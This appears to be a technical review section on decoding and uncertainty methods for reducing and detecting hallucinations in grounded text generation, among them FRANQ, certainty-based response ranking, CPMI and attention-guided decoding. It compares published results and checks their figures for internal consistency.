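The AlignScore classifier estimates $P(\text{faithful})$ by comparing the claim with the passages. In long answers, the program scores a faithful claim by the probability the model gave its tokens with the passages present. For an unfaithful claim, the program removes the passages, runs the model again on the same words, and uses their new probability, which indicates how well the claim fits the model's memory. It then uses a small set of labelled examples to convert both scores into estimated probabilities of truth.

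Suppose a passage gives a lighthouse's height and the answer adds the year it was built. If this claim has a 0.05 probability of being faithful to the passage, and its probability of being true is 0.90 if faithful and 0.95 otherwise, FRANQ estimates the probability that it is true as 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.95. Yet the claim is almost certainly a hallucination by the standard that UABS aims for.

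Fadeeva and colleagues tested FRANQ on claims from long answers to 76 questions by four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A language model with web search labelled the claims, and people checked those it had called false or unverifiable. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which are higher when false claims are ranked ahead of true ones. For Llama 3B, the main version of FRANQ scored 0.140, against 0.109 for maximum token entropy and 0.058 for the probability of the claim. For Llama 8B, maximum token entropy scored 0.102 and FRANQ 0.081. On short answers from Llama 3B, FRANQ had only a small advantage, averaging 0.631 over four question sets against 0.629 for the best ordinary uncertainty measure.

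The short-answer results also show why faithfulness and truth need different scores. AlignScore alone reached only 0.415 with Llama 3B, so whether the passages supported an answer was a weaker predictor of its truth than the model's uncertainty. In a further test, the researchers had GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half of the passages, then measured how well each score picked out answers to reject, where 0 is no better than chance. AlignScore scored −0.03, because an answer could now be faithful to the passages but still false. The probability of the answer without the passages scored 0.41, and FRANQ scored 0.48.

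These tools should rank differently for faithfulness. AlignScore measures it directly, while a high probability without the passages is a reason for suspicion if the passages don't contain the claim. Some decoding methods use a similar comparison to favour tokens that depend on the source. The distinction also matters when interpreting the other studies, because a measure can detect false answers well but unsupported ones poorly.

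### A much stronger correlation

The best result for token entropy comes from *Beyond the Context Window* (Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues, 2026). Across 2,000 answers to questions about financial filings, the paper reports a correlation of 0.85 (confidence interval 0.83 to 0.87) between hallucination and the average entropy of each answer's first 30 tokens. Of the answers with average entropy below 0.6, 94% were grounded in the documents, while 72% of those above 1.8 were hallucinated.

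They used this signal to decide when an answer from retrieved passages was good enough. If the entropy exceeded 1.2, the system discarded the answer and gave the full documents to a more expensive model. On the benchmark LongBench v2, the system scored 56.9% while sending only 18.2% of questions to the more expensive model, compared with 41.2% for retrieval alone and 58.4% for always using the full documents.

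Some of these figures are hard to interpret. If each answer has a yes-or-no label and the hallucination rate stays between 6% and 72% at every level of entropy, the correlation can't reach 0.85. With an overall hallucination rate of $m$, it satisfies

$$r^2 \le \frac{(m - 0.06)(0.72 - m)}{m(1 - m)}.$$

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 0.48 at $m \approx 0.29$, so $r$ is at most about 0.69. The limit would be higher if the rates were more extreme within the lowest and highest bands. Olufadewa and colleagues may instead have given the answers graded scores, such as the share of unsupported claims, but they do not explain how they labelled them.

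The benchmark result is also surprisingly good. Redirecting 18.2% of the questions raised the score by 15.7 points, so about 86% of the redirected questions must have gone from wrong to right, even though the expensive model scored only 58.4% overall. The figures would be easier to explain if the 18.2% excluded questions that a separate classifier had sent straight to the expensive model.

Even if the correlation is accurate, the choice of questions probably raised it. The researchers included misleading passages designed to produce high entropy. Of the 100 high-entropy failures they inspected, 67 came from retrieval errors in which the top passage was related to the question but factually contradictory. Mixing such questions with easier ones strengthens the correlation.

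### Why the results differ

The table lists the results by the kind of error that each test contained.

| Test | Errors | Basis of the labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari and Agrahari, edited answers | one detail changed on request | language model | perplexity, AUROC 81–91 |
| Ansari and Agrahari, one passage | natural, often with evidence missing | language models | perplexity, AUROC 20 and 28.5 in the two worst settings |
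| Ansari and Agrahari, RAGTruth | natural, by other models | people | perplexity, average AUROC 58 |
| Kuleshova and colleagues, RAGTruth | natural | people | maximum entropy, AUROC 54–67 |
| Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata | natural wrong answers | language model | perplexity, AUROC 51–83 |
| Soudani and colleagues, Llama2-chat | natural wrong answers | match with the correct answer | predictive and semantic entropy, AUROC 62–73 |
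| Olufadewa and colleagues | many from misleading passages | not explained | average entropy, correlation 0.85 |

How well uncertainty detects errors seems to depend most on the source of the error. It works well when something disturbs an otherwise predictable answer, such as an edited date or a passage that conflicts with other evidence, but badly when the model has a fluent answer from memory that the documents don't contradict. The two strongest results in the table come from tests that created such disturbances on purpose. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) also separates natural hallucinations from induced ones, and cites earlier work showing that the two differ.

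Differences in what the studies label as an error explain some of the rest. Two of the studies in the table count an answer as an error only if it is wrong, whether or not the documents support it. A correct answer from memory that the documents don't support is therefore a success in those tests and an error in RAGTruth. Ridder and colleagues reduce this confusion by asking only about facts whose Wikipedia references date from after 23 May 2024. The models they tested could not have learned these facts in training, so a correct answer has to come from the document.

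The models and statistics also differ. Perplexity scored 53 with Gemma2-9B and 74 with Llama-3.1-8B on the same SQuAD questions, so changing only the model can make a nearly useless signal fairly good. Olufadewa and colleagues used a newer model, Llama 4, and report a correlation instead of an AUROC. No one has run their measure on RAGTruth, or maximum entropy on their financial questions, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

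Even the favourable results do not show whether uncertainty can help UABS choose between answers to the same question. A correlation across 2,000 answers can instead help a system decide which questions need more evidence. None of these studies measured epistemic uncertainty with separately trained models, the method that worked best on captions.

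## Choosing among finished responses by certainty

A program can also generate several complete responses and choose one. Wan and colleagues call their version certainty-based response ranking. It works with sampling, where the UABS penalty cancels out, and in their dialogue tests it raised faithfulness far more than UABS did. They attribute the larger gain to measuring certainty over the whole sequence, although the more successful of their two scores averages over tokens.

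### Ranking five responses

The program samples five responses to the same prompt independently, scores each one, and outputs the one with the highest score. Wan and colleagues tested two scores. The first is the average log-probability of the response's tokens:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The second measures agreement. An entailment classifier estimates the probability $E$ that two responses support each other, and each response's score is the sum over all $N$ candidates:

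$$A(y^{(i)}) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} E(y^{(i)}, y^{(j)}).$$

Suppose the source gives a lighthouse's height as 60 metres and does not mention its age. The model samples three responses, with these invented scores:

| Response | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average log-probability | Agreement with the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is 60 metres tall | 6 | −3.6 | −0.60 | 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95 |
| The lighthouse is a tower that stands 60 metres tall | 11 | −4.4 | −0.40 | 0.90 + 0.03 = 0.93 |
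| It is very old | 5 | −2.5 | −0.50 | 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 |

(The token counts include the end marker. The agreement scores leave out each response's agreement with itself, which adds about 1 to all of them.)

The average log-probability selects the second response and agreement selects the first, both of which are faithful. The total log-probability, which ordinary beam search uses, selects the unsupported claim about age because it is the shortest response.

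Neither score looks at the source directly. The source affects the probabilities and the samples, but no step compares a response with the passage.

Sampling five responses takes five times as much generation as sampling one. Measuring agreement also requires comparing every pair of responses, which takes 10 comparisons for five responses and 190 for twenty.

### Results with sampling

The table gives the share of GPT2-small's responses that the FaithCritic classifier judged faithful.

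| Sampling method and ranking | FaithDial | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, one response | 83.4% | 32.1% | 12.4% |
| Top-k, ranked by probability | 95.6% | 46.3% | 16.5% |
| Top-k, ranked by agreement | 89.9% | 34.2% | 14.3% |
| Nucleus, one response | 91.2% | 38.3% | 14.6% |
| Nucleus, ranked by probability | 97.6% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Nucleus, ranked by agreement | 95.7% | 40.8% | 15.1% |

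On FaithDial, ranking by probability removed about 73% of the unfaithful responses with either sampling method. Wan and colleagues also tested GPT2-medium, T5-base and OpenLlama-3B. Across the four models, two sampling methods, three datasets and two scores, ranking raised the faithful share in 47 of 48 comparisons. The exception was T5 with nucleus sampling on TopicalChat, where ranking by probability lowered the share from 26.4% to 23.8%. With beam search, ranking helped in only 16 of 24 comparisons.

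Sampling more responses helped a little. With nucleus sampling on FaithDial, going from 5 to 20 candidates raised GPT2-small's share of faithful responses from 97.6% to 98.7% when candidates were ranked by probability, and from 95.7% to 97.7% when they were ranked by agreement.

When few responses are unfaithful, the correlation between a score and hallucination is limited, as it was for captions, so these gains can be larger than the correlations suggest. Over the sampled FaithDial responses, average log-probability correlated with hallucination at −0.17 to −0.27, depending on the model, and agreement at −0.07 to −0.17. Only 8.8% of GPT2-small's nucleus samples were unfaithful. If the scores of faithful and unfaithful responses follow normal distributions with equal variance, GPT2-small's correlation of −0.265 corresponds to an AUROC of about 75.

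Choosing the best of five responses also works well with a moderate signal. Under the same assumption, and if the five responses are independent, a score with that correlation would leave 2.4% of the chosen responses unfaithful, which matches the experimental result. For agreement, the correlation of −0.165 predicts 4.3%, which also matches. For the other three models, the prediction for ranking by probability is within about one percentage point of the result.

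This match suggests that, on FaithDial, the signal works about as well within a prompt as across prompts. If GPT2-small's unfaithful responses had come mainly from a few difficult prompts, the five samples for a prompt would often all have been unfaithful, and ranking would have helped less. This is relevant to UABS, where one doubt is that a correlation pooled over many sources may not help to choose between texts for the same source.

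Part of the gain may come from style. FaithCritic may favour the style of FaithDial, and responses that these models give a high average probability are typical of FaithDial. Wan and colleagues report no human judgements of the ranked responses and no measure of how informative those responses are.

The examples show both real corrections and safer phrasing. One passage says that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, Mississippi, and moved to Memphis at 13. The single sample said he was born in Memphis, while ranking by agreement chose a response that said Mississippi. For a passage about Presley's first single with the record label RCA, ranking by probability chose a reply that begins by admitting ignorance about "his usual fans" and then gives the single's title and year. Models learn this fallback pattern from FaithDial, and choosing it more often would raise the score even when a direct answer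 was available.

The choice of decoding method mattered more than ranking did. On FaithDial, beam search was the least faithful of the three methods for GPT2-small but the most faithful for T5. T5 scored 99.3% with beam search, 87.7% with nucleus sampling and 78.8% with top-k. Ranking T5's nucleus samples by probability raised their score to 95.3%, still below beam search. On CMU-DoG, T5's best result from ranked samples was 54.8%, while beam search alone reached 66.1%. GPT2-small's low beam search score may reflect a fault in the code, but T5's results suggest trying a different decoding method before generating five responses to rank.

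### What differs from UABS

Agreement is the only score that compares whole responses, but the token-based probability score beat it in 23 of 24 comparisons in the sampling tests. If working token by token were the problem, agreement should have done better.

Unlike UABS, ranking by probability also uses the chosen token's probability instead of the entropy, divides by length, scores only finished responses, and chooses among samples instead of beam candidates. No experiment has tested these differences one at a time, but there is some evidence about each.

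*Don't Throw Away Your Beams* includes a comparison that separates the effect of using entropy from the effect of dividing by length. It used several scores to decide which answers to reject on CoQA and HotpotQA, two sets of questions about supplied passages. The measure is the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for always rejecting the worst first. For the base version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* reports these results:

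| Score | CoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Average log-probability | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Average entropy | 0.36 | 0.49 |

Dividing by length nearly doubled the HotpotQA result, while replacing the chosen token's probability with the entropy changed little. But averaged over six question sets, dividing the log-probability by length helped two of the six models and slightly hurt the other four, and entropy did better than average log-probability for four of the six. Entropy cannot separate two continuations of the same prefix, but this matters less in these tests because they compare answers to different questions.

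Length may also explain the gain that Wan and colleagues found with beam search on FaithDial, where ranking by probability raised GPT2-small's share of faithful responses by 7.9 points. Beam search is deterministic, so five runs would all give the same response, and Wan and colleagues do not explain how they obtained different candidates. If they ranked the finished texts left in the beam, and their beam search did not already correct for length, the whole gain came from dividing by length.

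*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) examines a sampler that discards weak candidates while the model is writing, then ranks the finished answers by a second model's probabilities. In eleven measurements with three models, the final ranking gave correct answers almost exactly the weight they would have had if every answer counted equally, and all of the sampler's gain came from discarding weak candidates. The paper concludes that ranking complete answers by model probability should not be expected to help.

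That conclusion is too broad for grounded generation, since ranking by probability clearly raised the scores on FaithDial. The sampler had also removed weak candidates during generation, so the remaining ones may have been too similar for another ranking to separate. Still, the result suggests that waiting for the finished text has no advantage in itself.

### Rejecting captions with a doubtful object

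In *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*, Petryk, Darrell and colleagues (2023) tested token-level scores more directly by using the probability of a few important tokens to choose among finished image captions.

Their program runs beam search with a width of 25 and checks the captions in order, starting with the most probable. In each caption, it finds the words for MSCOCO objects and takes the lowest token probability for each object as the model's confidence in that object. It returns the first caption whose objects all meet a confidence threshold. If all 25 fail, it returns the most probable caption.

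The researchers set the threshold on separate images so that at least 99% of the objects that passed were correct. They then tested three sizes of the captioning model OFA on 20,252 images. The table gives the share of captions with at least one invented object.

| Method | Large | Base | Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable caption | 2.79% | 3.78% | 11.01% |
| Choice by image-text matching | 2.57% | 3.22% | 9.42% |
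| Rejection by token probability | 1.81% | 2.47% | 9.87% |
| Rejection by learned confidence | 1.74% | 2.05% | 8.79% |

For the large model, rejecting doubtful objects reduced the number of captions with invented objects by about 200. This reduction is more than six times its standard error. CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, fell from 144.4 to 140.7.

The image-text matching score comes from the same family of models and measures how well a whole caption fits the image. Although it is a sequence-level score, it removed fewer invented objects than token probability did for the two larger models. It also damaged their captions more, lowering the large model's CIDEr to 126.5. Matching removed more invented objects than token probability only for the smallest model.

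The learned version replaces token probability with a small trained network that reads the image and the whole caption, including words the model had not yet generated when it chose the object word. The improvement over token probability was small for the large model. When the extra data was used to train the captioning model instead, the rate fell only to 2.20%, though CIDEr rose to 153.3.

The learned version changed about 27% of the large model's captions. Among the changed captions, the share with an invented object fell from 6.78% to 2.81%. Some changes replaced a specific word with a vaguer one, such as "vehicle" for "car" or "fruit" for "apples". Petryk and colleagues also found that the network rejected some captions for mentioning a table that was visible but missing from the annotations.

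This method scores only the words that matter, while UABS adds up uncertainty over every token. It also uses the probability of the chosen word, so it can reject "bed" and keep "rug" after the same prefix. Token-level information was enough, at least for captions, when used selectively.

The method requires specifying which words to check, which is easy with 80 object types but harder for open-ended replies. A reply about a lighthouse could misstate its height, age or architect. The rule also accepts any caption that names none of the listed objects, and the researchers do not report how many real objects the new captions left out. The comparison with UABS is also indirect, because OFA is a much stronger model than the ones Xiao and Wang used.

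### Minimum Bayes risk with several models

Ranking by agreement is a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method from machine translation. The idea is to choose the text that would be most useful on average if the right answer were a random draw from the model. The program needs a utility function $u(y, y')$, which measures how similar two texts are. It samples a set of candidates $\mathcal{H}$ and picks

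$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y' \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{H}} u(y, y').$$

With entailment as the utility, this is the agreement score of Wan and colleagues.

Daheim and colleagues extend the method to account for uncertainty about the model itself. They treat several trained models as samples of plausible weights and choose the text with the highest average utility across them. A text that only one model is likely to generate gains little utility from the others.

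The models are combined in two ways. In the token-level version, the program averages the models' next-token probabilities at each step, as UABS does, and generates all the candidates from the average. In the sequence-level version, each model generates its own candidates, and the program compares the finished texts.

These give different probabilities to the same text. Suppose one model gives probability 0.9 to "60" and then 0.9 to "metres", and another gives 0.9 to "200" and then 0.9 to "feet". At each step, each model gives the remaining 0.1 to the other option, and each gives the same unit the higher probability whichever number comes first.

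| Text | First model | Second model | Average over whole texts | Average at each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 metres | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 200 feet | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 60 feet | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 200 metres | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Averaging at each token makes "60 feet" as probable as "60 metres", although neither model favours it. Averaging over whole texts avoids this blend.

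In practice, the sequence-level version was not always better. Daheim and colleagues trained four models independently and tested them on German-to-English translation. They report BLEU and, as a measure of hallucination, LaBSE, which compares the meaning of the translation with that of the source. Higher scores are better on both.

| Method | BLEU, sampling | BLEU, beam search | LaBSE, sampling | LaBSE, beam search |
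|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 33.7 | 35.9 | 85.3 | 86.4 |
| Four models, token-level | 34.6 | 38.6 | 85.9 | 87.3 |
| Four models, sequence-level, one pool | 36.0 | 38.3 | 86.0 | 87.2 |
| Four models, sequence-level, separate sets | 35.4 | 37.4 | 86.1 | 87.0 |

The "one pool" version compares each candidate with the candidates from all the models. The "separate sets" version compares only candidates from the same model, which takes a quarter as many comparisons if the sets are the same size.

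Which version is better depends on how the program generates its candidates. With beam search, the token-level version scored highest. With sampling, the sequence-level versions led clearly in BLEU and very slightly in LaBSE. Results were similar for English-to-German translation, where the token-level and pooled versions almost tied under beam search (29.0 BLEU each) and the pooled version was ahead under sampling (24.7 against 24.0).

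Some of the gain under sampling comes from having more candidates. A single model with 40 candidates instead of 20 reached a BLEU of 34.5, nearly as high as the token-level ensemble. Under beam search, doubling the candidates raised the single model only to 36.1, well below the ensemble.

The models also need to differ from one another. Daheim and colleagues found that, for translation models trained from scratch, using four slightly different models from a single training run was not consistently better than using one. Independently trained models gave consistent improvements, and results improved as the models' outputs became more varied.

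The evidence from summarisation is mixed. An ordinary Gemma-2B model trained to summarise BBC articles scored 27.5 on FactCC, an automatic check of a summary against its article. Four separately trained versions scored 27.4 when the program pooled their candidate summaries and 32.9 when it kept them in separate sets. The reason for such a large difference is unclear, so the higher score needs to be replicated.

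The method can also be used to decide when not to answer. A low average utility among a source's candidates means that they differ from one another, and the program can then pass the request to a person. This worked well with sampled candidates, even for a single model, but failed completely for a single model with beam search candidates, because those are too similar for their agreement to be very informative.

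### Where the candidates come from

Selecting for agreement can even make the output less faithful, depending on the candidates. In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) had three models write 16 candidate summaries of each news article in the CNN/DailyMail collection. They measured how well each candidate agreed with 64 other summaries sampled from the same model. They separately checked each candidate against the article with FENICE, an automatic metric. The table gives the chosen summaries' average score on FIZZ, another metric that compares a summary with its article.

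| Method of choice | Sampled candidates | Diverse beam search candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 39.4 | 68.4 |
| Agreement only | 47.3 | 60.6 |
| FENICE only | 55.8 | 68.9 |
| 75% agreement, 25% FENICE | 52.4 | 65.9 |

Choosing by agreement improved the sampled summaries but made the beam search summaries worse. A likely reason is that the 64 comparison summaries were always samples. Agreement is higher for candidates that resemble a typical sample, and here typical samples were much less faithful than beam search output.

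In both cases, checking the candidates against the article did better on this metric than agreement did. FENICE and FIZZ work on similar principles, which gives FENICE an advantage. Soetedjo and colleagues prefer the combination, which did better on several other measures and which human judges preferred to the other systems. As in the dialogue test, the decoding method had a larger effect than any ranking, making a difference of 29 points before any ranking took place.

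Beam search can still supply useful candidates for measuring agreement. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, presented at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, replaces ten samples with the ten texts in the beam to avoid duplicates. When answers are two to four tokens long, 30% to 50% of the samples repeat an earlier one. For an answer $y_*$, it measures

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\,\bigl(1 - s(b_i, y_*)\bigr),$$

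where $s$ is the similarity in meaning and $w_i$ is candidate $b_i$'s share of the ten candidates' total probability. A high value means that the model gives much of its probability to answers with a different meaning.

This raised the prediction-rejection ratio, averaged over six question sets, for all six models, by 0.001 to 0.046. The results were less consistent on questions with a passage. For the base version of Gemma 3, the ratio rose from 0.578 to 0.600 on CoQA but fell from 0.626 to 0.611 on HotpotQA.

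The advantage disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more, which have fewer duplicates. This fits the theory, which guarantees that the ten beam candidates give a better estimate than ten samples if they hold more than 84% of the model's total probability. They did for 30% to 40% of the shortest TriviaQA answers, but ten candidates will rarely hold that much of the probability for a long reply. FaithDial replies average 21 tokens, so the method would probably add little there. Moreover, it was tested for detecting wrong answers rather than for choosing among responses.

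### When every response makes the same mistake

Agreement reduces errors that vary from one response to the next, but it can't remove an error the model makes every time. If the second response in the lighthouse example had been "It has stood for over a century", it would have agreed with "It is very old", and both unsupported claims would have outranked the correct height.

If a model tends to make one particular mistake, ranking by agreement can make that mistake more frequent. Suppose each sampled response has a 0.6 chance of saying the lighthouse is old, which is unfaithful, and a 0.4 chance of giving its height, and that the program chooses the more common claim. With one response, the output is unfaithful 60% of the time. With five, this rises to 68%, and with 21 to about 83%, because with more samples the program finds the model's most likely answer more reliably. This doesn't happen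 when the unfaithful responses all say different things, which may be why agreement still helped slightly on TopicalChat even though most of the responses there were unfaithful.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such repeated mistakes when models answer questions without a source. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

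They then tested how well different scores separated each kind of error from correct answers, using four models and two question sets.

| Score | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 82–92 | 36–54 |
| Token probability | 65–86 | 46–63 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because these are errors on which all the samples agree. Token probability also performs worse on them, which is more informative because the definition doesn't require the wrong answers to be probable. Ranking by probability therefore only partly corrects the failure of ranking by agreement to catch these errors.

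A second model can expose some of these errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on one model's internal activations, then added a second classifier that used another model's activations as it read the same answer. For Llama3.1-8B on science questions, the second classifier raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 79 to 87.

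These models answered from memory, so the rates do not apply to grounded generation. But samples can also agree on unsupported content when the model is given a source. If a dialogue model has learned to tell personal stories, five samples may all include one. If a search returns no useful passage, all five may give the same answer from memory.

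## Token-level methods that measure dependence on the source

UABS and ranking by certainty never compare a text directly with its source. A decoding method can make this comparison at each token by measuring how much the source raises that token's probability. Several methods apply this measure only, or mainly, where entropy is high, so they use uncertainty to determine when to intervene and the source to determine which token to favour.

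### Subtracting the probability without the source

Van der Poel and colleagues use two models in a method they call conditional pointwise mutual information decoding (CPMI). A summariser reads the article and gives each possible next token $v$ a probability $p(v \mid c)$, where $c$ is the source together with the prefix. A separate language model sees only the prefix $y$ and gives the same token a probability $q(v \mid y)$. The token's score is

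$$s(v) = \log p(v \mid c) - \lambda\, g(c)\, \log q(v \mid y),$$

where $g(c)$ is 1 if the summariser's entropy is at or above a threshold $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. (Here $\lambda$ is the weight on the second model, not on uncertainty.) Below the threshold, the method is ordinary beam search. Above it, with $\lambda = 1$, the score is the logarithm of $p/q$, which is positive when the source makes the token more likely. The reasoning is that an uncertain summariser falls back on tokens that were common in its training data, and these tokens also have a high probability without the source.

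In the cat example, the entropy after "a cat on a" is 1.08, so the correction turns on if the threshold is 1.0. Suppose a language model that can't see the photograph expects cats to be on beds.

| Next token | With the photograph | Without it | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 0.40 | 0.70 | −0.92 | −0.74 |
| rug | 0.35 | 0.10 | −1.05 | 0.10 |
| chair | 0.25 | 0.20 | −1.39 | −0.58 |

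The choice flips from "bed" to "rug", as it would with any weight above about 0.07. UABS can't make this change because its penalty is the same for both words. The CPMI correction differs from token to token, so it could also work with greedy decoding and sampling.

A token can depend on the source without being correct. If the language model instead gives "rug" 0.28 and "chair" 0.02, the scores become −0.41 for "rug" and 0.57 for "chair". The caption then puts the cat on a chair that isn't there, because the photograph raised the probability of "chair" by the largest factor.

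In beam search, the printed formula also rewards prefixes for passing through uncertain positions, because $\log q$ is never positive and subtracting it can only raise a score. "A rug" now totals −0.59 and beats "the rug" at −1.02, the opposite of what UABS is meant to do. The program probably avoids this by rescaling the results into probabilities, which removes the bonus. CPMI lowered the average token scores in the paper, which could only have happened with rescaling.

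### Entropy where unsupported text begins

To check that entropy is a sensible trigger, van der Poel and colleagues used the human-written summaries of 500 BBC articles from the XSum dataset. Maynez and colleagues had already annotated these summaries for unsupported words. The table gives the average entropy at each kind of token for BART, a summariser with extensive pretraining, and for a transformer trained only on XSum.

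| Model | Supported tokens | First unsupported token | Later unsupported tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 2.390 | 3.115 | 2.449 |
| XSum transformer | 3.689 | 4.197 | 3.741 |

(The paper's appendix gives these figures under the opposite model names. The assignment in its main text, used here, is more plausible. BART's average negative log-probability on supported tokens was 2.15 and the other model's was 3.58, and in a well-calibrated model this average is close to the entropy.)

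Entropy was clearly higher at the first unsupported token than at supported ones, but almost back to normal at later tokens, as in the RAGTruth measurements. A trigger therefore has to work at the first unsupported token.

The best threshold for BART in the researchers' search was 3.60, above the average entropy of 3.115 for a first unsupported token. If the entropies are spread evenly around that average, the correction stays off at more than half of the places where unsupported text begins. It also stays off for any confident error. Journalists wrote the marked summaries, so the entropies come from places where a person went beyond the article, not where the model hallucinated.

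### Small and mixed gains

Van der Poel and colleagues compared CPMI with ordinary beam search at a width of 5. ROUGE-L measures overlap with the human summary. FACTScore uses a classifier that finds hallucinated tokens in XSum summaries, and FactCC uses one trained on a different news collection.

| Metric | BART, beam search | BART, CPMI | XSum transformer, beam search | XSum transformer, CPMI |
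|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.372 | 0.372 | 0.252 | 0.249 |
| FACTScore | 0.126 | 0.128 | 0.155 | 0.167 |
| FactCC | 0.232 | 0.227 | 0.221 | 0.193 |

The two faithfulness metrics moved in opposite directions for both models. The researchers trust FACTScore more because its classifier was built for XSum. If each metric scores each of about 11,300 test summaries as pass or fail, both changes for BART are smaller than one standard error. For the other model, the gain in FACTScore is about 2.5 standard errors and the loss in FactCC is about 5. The researchers also chose the threshold and weight using 500 articles from the test set, which slightly favours their method.

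The sample summaries are just as mixed. For an article about a drunk driver who killed a motorcyclist, CPMI changed BART's "a man has been jailed" to "a drink-driver has been jailed", which is correct and more specific. With the other model, CPMI produced a summary that said the crash had killed a couple.

In *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) retested CPMI with BART on 11,333 XSum articles and found almost no effect. They argue that the second model should be conditioned on the article's topic, because the tokens a summariser falls back on depend on that topic. For example, a summariser tends to use the word "warning" for an economics story even when the article is optimistic. Their version gives the second model three keywords from the article, so the subtraction removes what the topic alone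 would predict.

| Method | Correction applied | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | never | 60.02 |
| Mutual information | at every token | 60.06 |
| CPMI | above an entropy threshold | 60.09 |
| With topic keywords | at every token | 60.57 |
| With topic keywords | above an entropy threshold | 60.78 |

The last method's improvement over CPMI is statistically significant but small. Comparing the article with its topic added 0.55 points, and limiting the correction to uncertain tokens added another 0.21. Applying the same limit to plain mutual information added only 0.03.

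A random sentence copied from the article scored 97.64 on AlignScore, so decoding methods that favour the source can raise such a metric by copying more. ROUGE-L fell only from 35.90 to 35.81 with the keywords, so the summaries did not turn into copies, but 46% of the 500 summaries that two of the researchers reviewed still contained errors.

Mutual information has had larger effects in dialogue. *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (2023) used it as the objective for beam search in document-grounded dialogue. On TopicalChat, which the UABS dialogue test also used, the faithfulness metric Q2 rose from 0.68 to 0.73, while BLEU, which measures similarity to human replies, fell from 6.63 to 5.65. On MultiDoc2Dial, Q2 rose from 0.63 to 0.65 and BLEU fell from 30.56 to 28.95. The drop in BLEU resembles the loss UABS caused on captions, but human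 replies in TopicalChat are often unfaithful, so some of the drop there may be desirable.

### Using attention to the passage

A model's attention weights show which parts of the input contribute to its next prediction, so they can be used to measure a passage's influence without running a second model. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* combines these weights with entropy in question answering.

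The method builds on the finding that when Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was given the correct passage but still answered wrongly, the first token of the right answer ranked second, third or fourth in 43% of cases and in the top ten in 66%. Slightly increasing the passage's influence could therefore correct many errors.

At each step, a simple classifier looks at ten of the model's attention heads and picks out the passage tokens that the model is using. The researchers trained it on only 100 examples. The program turns the attention to those tokens into a distribution $U$, keeps the part that falls on the model's ten most probable next tokens, and adds it to the original probabilities:

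$$P' = P + \alpha\, H_{\text{norm}}\, U.$$

$H_{\text{norm}}$ is the entropy divided by its maximum, so it ranges from 0 to 1. $\alpha$ is 2 for base models and 4 for chat models.

Suppose a passage dates a lighthouse to 1890, but the model gives "1870" a probability of 0.35 and "1890" only 0.20. (We treat each year as one token.) If half of $U$ falls on "1890" and the normalized entropy is 0.36, the score of "1890" rises by 2 × 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.36 to 0.56, which puts it ahead of "1870".

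The entropy of 0.36 in this example is the average for wrong answers. With the average for right answers, 0.29, "1890" would still have ranked first, at 0.49. On average, entropy makes the push only about a quarter stronger for wrong answers than for right ones, so the attention signal must account for most of the method's effect. The reported ablations vary $\alpha$, the classifier's training data and the number of tokens eligible for a boost, but none replaces the entropy with a constant, a test that would show how much entropy contributes.

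The table gives the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven question sets whose passages contain the answer. It includes two earlier methods that run the model with and without the passage and amplify the difference. CAD does this at every token, and COIECD adds an entropy-based constraint.

| Model | Greedy | CAD | COIECD | Attention-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.1 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 49.3 |
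| Llama 2 7B, chat | 57.8 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.7 | 49.0 | 50.6 | 55.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 59.9 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 61.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.6 | 39.0 | 48.3 | 59.5 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 57.0 | 50.7 | 56.8 | 59.0 |

CAD did worse than greedy decoding for all six models, while COIECD did better for five of them. The two methods differ in more than when they apply the contrast, but these results are some evidence against applying it equally at every token.

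The attention-guided method gained 5 to 13 points with base models but only 0.6 to 2.0 with models trained to follow instructions. The researchers suggest that this training makes models less uncertain, which leaves the method less to adjust. Since most people use instruction-trained models, the method may help newer systems only a little.

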